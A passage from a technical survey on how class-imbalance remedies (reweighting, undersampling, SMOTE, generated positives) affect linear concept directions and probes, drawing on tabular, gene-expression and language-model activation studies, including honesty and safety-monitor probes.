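Blagus and Lusa (2013, *SMOTE for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data*) derived this result for individual features. Pérez-Ortiz, Tiňo and colleagues (2019, *Exploiting Synthetically Generated Data with Semi-Supervised Learning for Small and Imbalanced Datasets*) showed that for Gaussian data, the principal axes stay the same while every variance falls by a third.

SMOTE picks nearest neighbours, which may resemble each other more than random pairs do. If their values have a correlation of $r$, the variance factor becomes $(2+r)/3$. Blagus and Lusa found in simulations that independence ($r = 0$) is a good approximation in high dimensions but not in low ones. Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet (2024) proved in *Do we need rebalancing strategies?* that if $k$ stays at 5 while the number of positives grows, each synthetic point ends up very close to the positive it started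 from, so SMOTE approaches duplication.

Reaching this limit takes a very large number of positives in high dimensions, because the distance between a synthetic point and its starting point shrinks like $(k/n_1)^{1/d}$. With a million positives in 4,096 dimensions, this factor is still 0.997. It would take fewer positives if the activations varied mainly along a few directions.

With few positives, the synthetic points are even less spread out than the factor of two-thirds suggests. If there are five positives and each synthetic point can combine any two of them, the synthetic points' variance around their own average is only 47% of the true variance. The other 20 percentage points of the two-thirds come from the error in the average of the five real positives, which all the synthetic points share. The synthetic points also lie in a flat four-dimensional subspace, so the positives appear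 not to vary at all in the other 4,092 dimensions.

Standard errors calculated after SMOTE will be misleadingly small, because the formulas assume that hundreds of positives are independent when only a few are.

#### The mean difference

SMOTE hardly changes the mean difference. When it is equally likely to pick any other positive as the partner, the synthetic points average to the mean of the real positives, apart from random noise. With 7 positives and 391 synthetic points in the 4,096-dimensional example, this noise increases the squared error of the positive mean by about 1%.

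SMOTE's nearest-neighbour rule can reduce the influence of an outlier. Suppose one of seven positives is so far from the others that it is never among their five nearest neighbours. SMOTE then uses it only as a starting point for interpolation, so its weight is 1/14 in the average synthetic point, compared with 1/7 in the mean of the original positives.

#### The discriminant direction

For LDA, SMOTE has the effect of weighting the classes and shrinking the covariance of the positives. If the classes have the same covariance, the shrunken covariance is a multiple of the original, so the target direction doesn't change.

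In the two-dimensional example, the two classes have different covariances. With 5% positives, synthetic points make up 18/19 of the positive class after balancing. If they have two-thirds of the real points' covariance, the enlarged class has 68% of its original covariance. LDA's direction then turns from 16.6 to 38.6 degrees, short of the 45 degrees that class weighting would give. The new direction has an AUC of 0.735, close to the maximum of 0.736, but its recall at a 1% false-positive rate is 12%, down from 24%.

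#### The logistic direction

SMOTE doesn't change the max-margin direction. A synthetic point lies on the line segment between two positives, so its score lies between theirs. If both positives are on the correct side of the margin, the synthetic point is too, and adding it leaves the solution unchanged. On separable data, the logistic direction with a vanishing penalty is therefore the same with and without SMOTE. With a very strong penalty, the logistic direction is the mean difference, which SMOTE barely changes. Any substantial effect must occur at intermediate penalties or when the data aren't separable.

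For Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, the target direction doesn't change in the non-separable case either. The symmetry argument from the discussion of small-sample bias still applies when one class has a shrunken covariance.

These calculations help explain the first simulation by Ma and colleagues. A linear direction can stay the same when the positives' variance changes, but a model that estimates each class's density uses that variance directly. Blagus and Lusa likewise expected SMOTE to harm classifiers that estimate a separate variance for each class.

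SMOTE isn't necessarily better than random duplication, even though its synthetic examples are more varied. In *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning*, Xia and Klusowski (2026) split the excess error after oversampling into the error that truly balanced data would give and an additional error that depends on how far the synthetic positives are from the true distribution. They showed that in moderately high dimensions this additional error is larger for SMOTE than for random duplication.

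### Generated positives

A generator can learn a distribution and sample from it instead of interpolating between examples. If it learns only from the seven real positives, its samples add no information about where the true average lies. A generator with outside information, such as a language model that writes new dishonest answers, could produce examples whose average is closer to or further from the true average than that of the seven real positives.

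The effect of generated positives on the mean difference depends on how far the generator's average is from the true one. We add 391 generated positives with the usual scatter to the earlier example of 7 positives and 398 negatives in 4,096 dimensions. The generator's average is off by some distance perpendicular to $\delta$.

| Error in the generator's average | Cosine with the true direction |
|---|---|
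| No generated positives | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.83 |
| 24 | 0.55 |
| 40 | 0.37 |

The break-even error of 24 is also the typical error in the average of seven real positives. Adding enough generated positives to balance the classes therefore helps only if their average is closer to the true positive mean than the average of the real ones is. Adding fewer can help even when the generated average is less accurate than the real one. For example, when the generated average has an error of 40, adding two generated positives raises the cosine slightly, from 0.55 to 0.57.

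Two errors of the same length in an estimated direction can harm a detector by different amounts. Sampling noise tends to cancel out when the direction scores a new activation, but a generator's error may be concentrated in one direction, such as a particular writing style. If real answers vary a lot in style, that error won't cancel out. Collecting more generated examples doesn't remove it.

Loffredo and colleagues trained a generative model on the positive class of a handwritten-digit dataset, then used it to produce new positives and used its likelihoods to decide which negatives to discard. A linear classifier did better with this procedure than with random resampling. But selecting negatives by likelihood changes their distribution, so it can rotate even the mean difference, which random undersampling leaves unbiased.

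### The remedies by estimator

In the table, every positive has the same number of copies, and the threshold for the mean difference is midway between the class averages.

| Remedy | Mean difference | Discriminant direction | Logistic direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the threshold | Changes only the threshold | Changes only the threshold | Changes only the threshold |
| Class weighting or duplication | No effect | Moves the threshold; turns the target if the covariances differ; noisier covariance when positives are few | Moves the threshold; can turn the target if the model is misspecified; no effect in the max-margin limit |
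| Random undersampling | Same target; more noise, which can also move the threshold | Same target as class weighting; more noise in the negative mean and covariance | Same target as class weighting; more noise |
| SMOTE | Almost no effect | Like class weighting, but with a smaller covariance for the positives | Moves the threshold; can turn the target; no effect in the max-margin limit |
| Generated positives | Turns the target if the generator's mean is off; can reduce noise | Also depends on the generator's covariance | Depends on the generator's whole distribution |
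| Averaged undersampling | Approaches the ordinary mean difference | Same target as class weighting; less noise than a single undersampled fit | Same target as class weighting; less noise than a single undersampled fit |

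## Rebalancing tests on simulated and tabular data

In theory, rebalancing mostly moves the threshold, but it can also change the LDA direction if the class covariances differ, and the logistic direction if the model is misspecified. Statisticians have tested rebalancing on simulated and tabular data, but they rarely measured the direction itself. The best evidence about the direction is usually the AUC, because error rates and predicted probabilities also depend on the threshold.

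### The dispute over discriminant analysis

Xie and Qiu (2007) claimed in *The Effect of Imbalanced Data Sets on LDA* that class imbalance harms LDA when the classes have unequal covariance matrices. As evidence, they compared the AUC on 10 real datasets before and after rebalancing.

Xue and Titterington (2008) disagreed in *Do unbalanced data have a negative effect on LDA?*, concluding that there was no reliable evidence that imbalance harms LDA. In their experiments on real and simulated data, rebalancing raised the median AUC relatively little but increased the median error rate by a relatively large amount. Rebalancing also changed LDA's performance when the covariances were equal, so they doubted that unequal covariances were the main cause of these changes.

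In *Why Does Rebalancing Class-Unbalanced Data Improve AUC for Linear Discriminant Analysis?*, Xue and Hall (2015) proved that for Gaussian LDA, rebalancing asymptotically improves AUC most when it makes the classes equal in size. This agrees with the formula for the AUC-optimal direction, which gives the two class covariances equal weight.

These findings are compatible. In the earlier two-dimensional example with unequal covariances and 5% positives, LDA with unlimited data gives:

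| Training | AUC | Error rate when 5% are positive |
|---|---|---|
| Original classes | 0.711 | 4.6% |
| Rebalanced classes | 0.736 | 32.7% |
| Rebalanced classes, intercept corrected | 0.736 | 5.0% |

Rebalancing improves the AUC slightly but multiplies the error rate by seven. Correcting the intercept for the true class share removes nearly all of the extra error, which shows that it comes from the threshold. The error rate is a poor guide to usefulness here, because labeling every example negative also gives 5.0%.

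Rebalancing still matters when the covariances are equal, because it moves the threshold. In the introduction's example with 1.7% positives, it would leave the direction and its AUC of 0.92 unchanged but raise the error rate from 1.6% to 16%.

A changed target can't explain an improvement in AUC on data with equal covariances, and random undersampling should slightly lower the AUC by adding noise. Xue and Hall's theorem is asymptotic, so it doesn't show that full balance is best with seven positives. With so few, giving their covariance half of the weight makes the estimate much noisier.

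Differences in validation may also have contributed to the contradictions among LDA studies. Jamaluddin and Mahat (2021), in *Validation assessments on resampling method in imbalanced binary classification*, attribute these contradictions to validation strategies as well as performance measures. If a researcher duplicates positives before splitting the data, copies of the same example can end up in both the training and test sets, which makes oversampling look better than it is.

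Matrix sketching, a proposed alternative to resampling, replaces the examples in a class with random linear combinations of them. *Matrix sketching for supervised classification with imbalanced classes* (Falcone, Anderlucci and Montanari, 2021) uses it to shrink the majority class or enlarge the minority class. For LDA, the paper keeps the original class averages and recomputes only the within-class scatter.

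Sketching preserves each class's total scatter on average, however many combinations it produces. It therefore adds noise to the pooled covariance used by LDA but leaves it unchanged on average, so the majority class still dominates. If the resulting classifier correctly identifies more minority-class samples than ordinary LDA, this is probably because it puts the cut-off midway between the class averages.

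### The best rebalancing rate for other metrics

Equal class sizes aren't always best for metrics that depend on the threshold. Kim and Chung (2021), in *The effect of rebalancing on LDA in imbalanced classification*, assumed normally distributed data and derived the best rebalancing rate for two such metrics, F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) and the Matthews correlation coefficient (the correlation between true and predicted labels). The best rate depended on the original imbalance and the distance between the classes. Rebalancing at that rate improved both metrics in simulations and on real datasets.

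A simple calculation for F1 shows how much the best rate can vary. It assumes Gaussian classes with equal covariances, 5% positive test examples, and unlimited data. The distance in the table is between the class means, measured in standard deviations along the LDA direction.

| Distance | F1, trained with 5% positives | F1, trained with 50% positives | Best training share | F1 at the best share |
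|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 28% | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 13% | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 8% | 0.77 |

At distances of 2 and 3, full rebalancing gives a lower F1 than no rebalancing. LDA finds the same direction at every training share in this example, so the rebalancing rate changes only the cut-off. A researcher could match the F1 of the best rate by choosing the cut-off directly.

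### Logistic risk models

Doctors often use logistic regression to estimate a patient's risk of a disease, so medical statisticians care about the predicted probabilities as well as the ranking of patients. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) tested random undersampling, random oversampling and SMOTE, which creates new positive examples by interpolating between real ones.

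The simulations covered 24 scenarios with 2,500 or 5,000 training examples, 3 to 24 predictors, and a positive class making up 30%, 10% or 1% of examples. Each scenario used 2,000 generated training sets and 100,000 new examples for measuring performance. The true model had an AUC of about 0.75.

No remedy ever gave a higher median AUC than training on the original data, and undersampling often gave a lower one, especially with few positives and many predictors. All three remedies made the predicted probabilities far too high. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured this error as the constant that must be added to the predicted log-odds to make them right on average. When 1% of cases were positive, the median constant was −4.5 or lower, close to the −4.60 expected from Bayes' rule after balancing such data. Refitting the intercept on the original data removed almost all of this error.

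The exception was unpenalised logistic regression with 24 predictors after undersampling to about 25 positives and 25 negatives. This left about two examples per predictor, which is the separability threshold for random labels in balanced data, and many fits had no finite solution. The original imbalanced data, with 2,500 examples or 104 per predictor, didn't have this problem.

A case study on ovarian tumours gave similar results. The training data covered 2,695 women, 518 of whom had malignant tumours, and the models used three predictors. The AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 with every method. With a probability cut-off of 0.5, ordinary logistic regression on the original data correctly classified 31% of malignant tumours and 96% of benign ones. Either rebalancing the data or lowering the cut-off to 0.192, the share of tumours that were malignant, changed these figures to 69% to 75% of malignant tumours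 and 74% to 78% of benign ones.

#### What the AUC can hide

The simulations are fair tests of sampling noise and thresholds, but they couldn't show whether rebalancing improves a misspecified model. The labels came from a logistic model with a linear score, so the target direction was the same at every class ratio.

These tests also didn't measure angles, and a small change in AUC can correspond to a large change in angle. With 1% positives, the two classes in these simulations are nearly spherical Gaussians, so the earlier formula relating AUC to angle applies. If the true direction has an AUC of 0.75, a direction 17 degrees away has an AUC of 0.74, and one 30 degrees away has 0.72.

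In the hardest scenario, with 24 predictors and about 25 positives among 2,500 examples, the sampling-error formula predicts an angle of about 46 degrees between the mean difference and the true direction. Undersampling would increase the angle to about 55 degrees but lower the AUC only from 0.68 to 0.65. These numbers are for the mean difference rather than the study's logistic fits, but they show that the AUC is a poor measure of the direction's accuracy when the classes overlap heavily.

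#### More models and real patients

*The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) extended the simulations to six methods, including support vector machines and random forests. The simulated data had 8 or 16 predictors, and 50%, 20% or 2% of examples were positive. Models trained on the original data always gave probabilities at least as accurate as those from models trained on rebalanced data. Unlike in the earlier logistic simulations, refitting didn't always restore the lost accuracy.

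In these simulations, the covariance of the positives was exactly 0.7 times that of the negatives. As shown earlier, rebalancing doesn't change the direction of either the LDA target or the logistic target when one class's covariance is a multiple of the other's. These simulations therefore couldn't detect a benefit from a better linear target.

Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Tipping the Balance* on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. They invited the developers of published risk models to retrain them on rebalanced data without changing anything else. Across all datasets and models, the median change in AUC was −0.002 for oversampling, −0.004 for undersampling (not statistically significant) and −0.01 for SMOTE. The Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, rose by a median of 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the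 method.

Most of the models were nonlinear. The logistic regressions are more relevant to concept directions, and their AUCs included:

| Outcome | Examples | Positive share | Original | Oversampling | Undersampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High ketone levels in diabetes | 1,768 | 21.6% | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Coronary artery disease | 4,407 | 11.1% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
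| Coronary artery disease, with a genetic score | 4,407 | 11.1% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Cardiovascular death in prediabetes | 5,636 | about 3% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

The last row shows by far the largest losses, but its baseline is suspicious. The supposedly uncorrected model overestimated the log-odds by 3.30, about as much as balancing data with 3% positives would cause. Its Brier score was 0.201, while predicting 3% for everyone would score about 0.03. The original model may already have used class weights. If so, the row compares rebalancing methods with each other, not with an uncorrected model. It would still show that undersampling and SMOTE can hurt a ranking badly, even with more than a hundred positives and only seven predictors.

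In one case, undersampling raised the AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 for a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care, using a dataset with 3.7 million measurements. But the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.22 to 0.19. The two-dimensional example shows the same kind of conflict between the overall ranking and the top of the ranking. A random forest doesn't have a single direction, so its results provide little evidence about linear probes.

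### Firth's penalty with rare events

When positives are few, Firth's penalty is an alternative to resampling. It reduces the small-sample bias in logistic coefficients, but it also pulls predicted probabilities towards 0.5. In *Firth's logistic regression with rare events*, Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2017) proposed two ways to keep the bias reduction without shifting the probabilities.

The penalty pulls towards 0.5 because it is equivalent to adding artificial examples. Each real example contributes two artificial copies with small weights, one for each label. Half of the artificial weight is therefore on positives, which is far too much when real positives are rare.

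The first method, FLIC, fits the model with Firth's penalty and then re-estimates only the intercept. The second, FLAC, adds a variable that marks which examples are artificial. This variable absorbs the high share of positives among them, so that share doesn't distort the intercept.

Puhr and colleagues illustrate the methods with 105 people and one yes-or-no risk factor. The event happened to 5 of the 100 people without the factor and 1 of the 5 people with it. The slope in the last column is the difference in log-odds between the two groups.

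| Method | Risk without the factor | Risk with the factor | Average risk | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 5.0% | 20.0% | 5.7% | 1.56 |
| Firth's penalty | 5.4% | 25.0% | 6.4% | 1.76 |
| FLIC | 4.9% | 22.8% | 5.7% | 1.76 |
| FLAC | 5.2% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 1.31 |

FLIC never changes the direction because it changes only the intercept. FLAC changes the other coefficients too. With one variable, this changes only the length of the weight vector, but with several variables it can change the vector's direction.

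They tested the methods in 45 simulated scenarios with ten variables, 500 to 3,000 examples and positive shares of 1% to 10%. Firth's penalty overestimated the average risk by up to 19.4%, and FLIC and FLAC removed this error. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the standardised coefficients in datasets of 3,000 examples with strong effects:

| Expected positives | Ordinary | Firth and FLIC | FLAC | Ridge |
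|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.231 | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.210 |
| 60 | 0.158 | 0.153 | 0.151 | 0.155 |
| 150 | 0.103 | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.102 |

The number of positives matters much more than the method. Raising it from 30 to 150 divides the error of ordinary logistic regression by 2.24, the square root of five. Wang's theory predicts this rate when positives are rare, and this result confirms it for ten variables instead of one.

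The coefficient errors combine errors in length and angle, so they can't be used to identify the method that gives the best direction. With 30 positives, the ridge penalty had an average bias of 0.102 per coefficient, compared with 0.008 for Firth's penalty. If the ridge penalty had shrunk all the coefficients by the same factor, this bias would not have changed the vector's direction. The AUC differed little between methods, so it can't be used to identify the best direction either.

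### More variables than examples

Gene-expression data are more like language-model activations, because they have thousands of variables and often fewer than a hundred examples. In *Class prediction for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data*, Blagus and Lusa (2010) simulated 80 training examples with up to 10,000 variables. In their main tests of remedies for imbalance, 20 of 1,000 variables had class means one standard deviation apart, and the classifiers used the 40 variables that seemed to differ most between the classes.

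When trained on 4 minority and 76 majority examples, every classifier tested assigned all new examples to the majority class. Discarding 72 majority examples to balance the classes raised accuracy on the minority class from zero to about 70% and lowered accuracy on the majority class from 100% to about 70%.

This looks like strong evidence for undersampling, but the sampling-error formulas suggest a different explanation. Suppose that we keep all 1,000 variables, that they are independent with variance 1, and that we use the nearest-mean rule:

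| Training examples | Cosine with the true direction | AUC | Minority correct | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 76 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0% | 100% |
| 4 and 76, corrected cut-off | 0.27 | 0.80 | 72% | 72% |
| 4 and 4 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 67% | 67% |

The formulas reproduce the apparent success of undersampling, even though it makes the direction worse. Correcting the cut-off would work better.

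Results on real tumours support this explanation. Blagus and Lusa used gene activity to predict whether breast cancers had receptors for the hormone oestrogen. When trained on 20 receptor-positive and 5 receptor-negative tumours, all the classifiers got more than 90% of the common class right but only about 20% to 60% of the rare class. When trained on 5 of each, they got about 75% of each class right, but most had a lower AUC than when trained on the larger, imbalanced set.

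Training on many different undersampled datasets and taking a majority vote recovered some of the loss. On the tumour data, this raised the AUC compared with undersampling once. In the simulation with a 10% minority share, it also narrowed the range containing 95% of the accuracy results from 50–90% to 70–100%.

Random oversampling, which duplicates minority examples, barely changed most classifiers. The main exceptions were methods that classify an example by a vote of its three or five nearest neighbours, because copies of one minority example can outvote the other neighbours. Diagonal LDA, which divides each coordinate by its variance and ignores correlations, depends on averages and variances that duplication hardly affects. It was also the classifier least sensitive to imbalance.

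#### How selecting variables adds bias

Choosing the variables that differ most between the classes increased the bias towards the majority. The average of a small class is noisy, so the variables that appear to differ most are often ones whose minority average is wrong by chance. New minority examples don't share these chance deviations, so they look more like the majority.

Blagus and Lusa showed that variable selection can bias a nearest-neighbour classifier toward the majority class even when the classes don't differ. When 10% of the training examples belonged to the minority class, the classifier should have assigned about 10% of new examples to it. When they first selected 40 of the 10,000 variables, it assigned almost none. When some variables did differ between the classes, selection still improved accuracy overall because it removed a lot of noise.

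The same risk applies to a concept direction that uses only the coordinates that differ most between positives and negatives. With few positives, some of those coordinates will be selected by chance. Averaging over many undersampled datasets doesn't fix this, because they all contain the same positives.

#### SMOTE on gene-expression data

In their later study of SMOTE, Blagus and Lusa simulated similar data and also used three breast-cancer datasets with 7,650 to 22,283 variables and 99 to 249 tumours. In the simulations, SMOTE had almost no effect on diagonal LDA, only slightly reduced the majority bias of penalised logistic regression, and slightly increased the bias of a linear support vector machine. The AUCs of these classifiers were very similar with and without SMOTE, as we would expect if their directions hardly changed.

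SMOTE had a much larger effect on nearest-neighbour classifiers. Synthetic points vary less than real ones, so in high dimensions they tend to be closer to any new example. On the largest dataset, with all the variables and five neighbours, SMOTE raised accuracy on the minority class from 26% to 98%, but lowered it on the majority class from 97% to 13%. The AUC fell from 0.77 to 0.67. Advice about SMOTE based on nearest-neighbour classifiers therefore doesn't apply to linear probes.

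On the real data, changing the threshold worked better than undersampling for penalised logistic regression and support vector machines. This is more evidence that most of the damage from class imbalance was to the threshold.

The gene datasets have about as many variables as activations have coordinates, but the classifiers usually used only 40 of them, and the true directions are unknown. In the simulations, Blagus and Lusa knew the true direction but reported accuracy and AUC instead of the angle between the true and estimated directions. The results therefore support the theory about thresholds better than they test the accuracy of estimating a direction spread over thousands of coordinates.

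#### Imbalance and the choice of penalty

Imbalance can also affect a direction through how a researcher tunes it. In *Improved shrunken centroid classifiers for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data*, Blagus and Lusa (2013) studied classifiers that move each class average towards the overall average. Small differences shrink to zero, so the amount of shrinkage determines which variables remain in the direction.

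Researchers usually choose the setting that gives the lowest overall error in cross-validation. When one class is rare, this favours settings that assign nearly everything to the common class. Blagus and Lusa instead maximised the geometric mean of the two class accuracies, which is zero if the classifier gets every example of either class wrong. This worked better whenever the usual method was biased towards the common class.

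AUC would be a better tuning criterion for a concept direction because it does not depend on the cut-off, but any criterion would be unreliable with only seven positives.

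## Tests on language-model activations

Like experiments on tabular data, experiments on language-model activations measure how well a probe detects a concept, but not how close its direction is to the right one. They do help in deciding whether to discard negative examples when only a few positive ones are available.

### Keeping the extra negatives

Tyagi and Heimersheim compared using as many negatives as positives with using a larger set of negatives (1,750 for spam, 340 for honesty). They probed layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B for spam and layer 50 of Llama-3.3-70B for honesty. The honesty data came from MASK, a benchmark that uses a neutral question to elicit a model's belief, then a prompt that pressures it to answer differently. In both tasks, they kept only examples for which the model could give the right answer, so that the probes would not simply detect when it couldn't. Half the examples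 in each test set were positive.

They compared four kinds of probe:

- Linear probes were logistic regressions with a ridge penalty.
- Sparse-autoencoder (SAE) probes were logistic regressions on the output of a separate network, which rewrites each activation as thousands of features, most of them zero.
- Cosine probes compared an activation with the average positive and the average negative.
- Attention probes learned which tokens to rely on.

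The first three kinds of probe each came in four versions that combined an input's tokens differently, so there were 13 probes. The table gives the benefit of keeping the extra negatives, averaged over the five probes with the highest AUC in the range of 1 to 10 positives. Recall is measured at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Test data | AUC, 1–10 positives | Recall, 1–10 positives | AUC, 50–150 positives | Recall, 50–150 positives |
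|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | +0.045 | +0.093 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Honesty | +0.055 | +0.034 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | +0.012 | −0.031 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

When the probes were tested on the same kind of data they were trained on, adding negative examples helped if positives were scarce. With 50 or more positives, the extra negatives barely improved AUC, but they still raised recall on the honesty task by about four percentage points.

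The sampling-error formula for the mean difference gives a similar pattern. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a study of truth probes, found that activations with 8,192 coordinates varied mainly along fewer than 100 directions. Suppose, then, that activations vary equally in 100 directions and that the class means are three standard deviations apart.

| Positives | Negatives | Angle from the true direction | AUC | Recall at 1% false positives |
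|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 65° | 0.82 | 15% |
| 5 | 1,750 | 56° | 0.88 | 26% |
| 100 | 100 | 25° | 0.97 | 65% |
| 100 | 1,750 | 19° | 0.98 | 70% |

In both pairs of rows, the extra negatives roughly halve the squared error of the mean difference, as would doubling the number of positives in a balanced dataset. The angle improves by 8 degrees with 5 positives and by 6 degrees with 100. The AUC rises by 0.06 with 5 positives but by only 0.005 with 100, because it is already close to its ceiling. The disappearing gain in Tyagi and Heimersheim's experiment therefore doesn't show that extra negatives stop improving the direction.

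This is only a consistency check, since Tyagi and Heimersheim didn't measure angles or test the mean difference or LDA. They list both as future work. Their averages also mix different kinds of probe, and an SAE probe has no single direction in activation space because the autoencoder isn't linear.

Tyagi and Heimersheim call the results on text messages inconclusive. When there were more positives, the extra emails slightly lowered both measures. One possible reason is that a company's ordinary emails differ from spam in ways that ordinary text messages don't. More emails would then give a more precise estimate of a direction that is partly wrong for text messages.

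#### The cosine probe

The cosine probe is close to a mean difference, but class counts affect it in a way that they don't affect the mean difference. Its score for an activation $h$ is

$$\frac{h^\top}{\lVert h\rVert}\left(\frac{\hat\mu_1}{\lVert\hat\mu_1\rVert}-\frac{\hat\mu_0}{\lVert\hat\mu_0\rVert}\right)$$

The direction in brackets is the difference between the class averages after each is scaled to length 1. Noise makes an average of few examples longer than an average of many, so scaling shrinks the rare class's average more.

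Suppose that all activations share a large common component, unrelated to the concept, whose squared length equals the total variance within a class. A single positive scaled to length 1 contains 0.71 units of that component, while the scaled average of 1,750 negatives contains almost exactly 1, so subtracting leaves −0.29 units. With one positive and one negative, the two amounts are equal on average and cancel. Balanced counts therefore have an advantage for the cosine probe, although using fewer negatives adds noise. Subtracting the averages before any scaling removes the problem and keeps all the data.

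#### Weights and penalties

For the linear and SAE probes, Tyagi and Heimersheim weighted the loss so that both classes had the same total weight. They found this worked better than weighted sampling, which balances the classes by drawing examples at random and so adds noise.

The experiment therefore compares a balanced dataset with an imbalanced but reweighted one. It doesn't show what unweighted logistic regression would do.

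The strength of the penalty also differs between the two conditions. In scikit-learn, $C$ multiplies a loss summed over all examples, and Tyagi and Heimersheim kept $C$ at 1 in the main experiments. With balanced weights, each class's total weight is half the number of examples, which is 5 for a dataset of 5 positives and 5 negatives but 877.5 for one of 5 positives and 1,750 negatives. Relative to the loss, the penalty is about 175 times weaker in the larger dataset. Some of the measured difference could come from this change rather than from the information in the extra negatives.

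Tyagi and Heimersheim also compared the two conditions after tuning $C$ on a separate balanced validation set. This is a fairer comparison of penalties, but the validation set needs positives in addition to the 1 to 150 used for training, so someone with only five positives couldn't tune a probe this way.

These tests used the liblinear solver, which penalises the intercept. When the classes differ in size, this penalty can change the estimated concept direction. A replication with centred activations and an unpenalised intercept would remove this possible source of error.

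#### Larger models

Tyagi and Heimersheim repeated the spam experiment on Qwen3 models of different sizes, starting at 0.6 billion parameters. Larger models often needed fewer positive examples for the same performance, especially between 1 and 10 positives, but the trend wasn't perfectly regular. If larger models separate spam from ordinary email more widely relative to the scatter within each class, the same sampling noise would reduce performance less.

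### Positives written by a language model

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write new spam emails from sets of 1 to 10 real ones. They gave it the real emails, along with any it had already written, and asked for up to five more at a time. A script rejected batches with duplicates or the wrong number of emails.

Doubling the number of positives by adding generated emails worked best for the five strongest probes. It raised AUC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104 on average, about as much as doubling the number of real positives. Averaged over all 13 probes, tripling worked best. Performance got worse at 10 and 20 times the original number, particularly when there were very few real emails to start with. Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest that the probes began to fit the style of the generated emails.

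Cosine probes got much worse with heavy use of generated emails, while the benefit to linear probes levelled off. SAE probes kept improving even at 10 and 20 times the original number. On text messages, three to five times the original number tended to help.

A simple model shows what an imperfect generator would do to the mean difference. Let $E$ be the expected squared error in the average of the real positives, and let $B$ be the distance between the generator's average and the true one. If generated positives bring the total to $u$ times the original number and are independent of the real ones, the squared error of the combined average is

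$$\frac{E}{u} + \left(1-\frac1u\right)^2B^2$$

With a perfect generator, $B=0$ and the error keeps falling as $u$ grows. If $B^2=E$, the generator's average is as inaccurate as the real one, and the error is lowest at $u=2$, where it is $0.75E$. It then rises to $0.91E$ at $u=10$ and $0.95E$ at $u=20$.

This model explains why a small multiple can be best, but it doesn't fit all the results. Doubling the number of real positives would give an error of $0.5E$. Generated positives can match that only if $B$ is close to zero, but then adding more should help. One explanation is that later emails were worse than earlier ones. The prompt specified emails with a different structure from all the existing ones, which may have pushed later batches away from typical spam. Tyagi and Heimersheim also found that some generated emails were very similar to each other, so they would provide less information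 than the same number of independent examples.

Tyagi and Heimersheim doubt that the benefit would carry over to a new kind of misbehaviour. GPT-4o-mini presumably learned a lot about spam during training, but a model might not be able to write varied examples of something at the edge of its abilities, and people might not be able to check whether the examples were realistic.

### Nineteen class shares on 113 datasets

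In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest experiment on class shares. They collected 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences, and trained probes on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B with 19 different shares of positive examples, from 5% to 95%. The experiment doesn't settle how class shares affect a logistic probe.

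They asked whether SAE probes are worth adding to a researcher's toolkit. The basic toolkit had five methods, including logistic regression with a ridge penalty and a small neural network. For each dataset and share, they picked the method with the highest AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on test data. They then repeated the selection with SAE probes included.

Adding SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement at any class share. In a direct comparison, logistic regression on the original activations did better on average across datasets than SAE probes under class imbalance, as it did in the other conditions tested. Adding SAE probes also gave no meaningful improvement in Llama-3.1-8B.

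These results compare one kind of probe with another. The toolkit comparison doesn't isolate how logistic regression changes with the share of positives, because the selected method can change too. When the total number of examples is fixed, a lower share also means fewer positives, so even a curve of logistic regression AUCs would reflect both sampling noise and any change in the target.

Kantamneni and colleagues gave each test set the same share of positives as its training set. This makes AUC estimates noisier at extreme shares but doesn't bias them. Their smallest test sets had 100 examples, so a 5% share meant five positives. For Gaussian classes with a true AUC of 0.9, the standard error would be about 0.07, compared with 0.03 for a balanced test set of the same size. A fixed balanced test set, as in Tyagi and Heimersheim's experiment, makes results easier to compare across training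 shares.

Kantamneni and colleagues' validation-based selection procedure chose SAE probes more often when the classes were highly imbalanced, although this didn't improve test performance. They attribute a similar preference in very small datasets to ties, because several methods had a perfect validation AUC and the tie-breaking rule favoured SAE probes. Class imbalance could produce similar ties if it leaves only a few positives in the validation set.

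### Class weighting in safety monitors

Research on moving probes between models provides a more direct test of class weighting. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each activation by its angles to the activations of a fixed set of reference examples. These descriptions have the same length even when two models' activations have different numbers of coordinates, so a probe trained on one model can run on the other.

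In the safety task, six models answered 1,000 prompts from each of two datasets, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat, and another model labelled the answers safe or unsafe. Depending on the answering model, 2.0% to 12.2% of answers were unsafe on BeaverTails and 8.7% to 11.3% on Toxic-chat. At those rates, the 600 prompts used for training would give about 12 to 73 unsafe answers for BeaverTails and 52 to 68 for Toxic-chat.

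The default probe was an unweighted logistic regression. The table shows how its AUC changed when Bakker and Louizos balanced the class weights, with standard errors over three random seeds:

| Dataset | Same model | Moved to another model |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | +0.004 ± 0.001 | −0.021 ± 0.004 |
| Toxic-chat | −0.002 ± 0.002 | −0.009 ± 0.002 |

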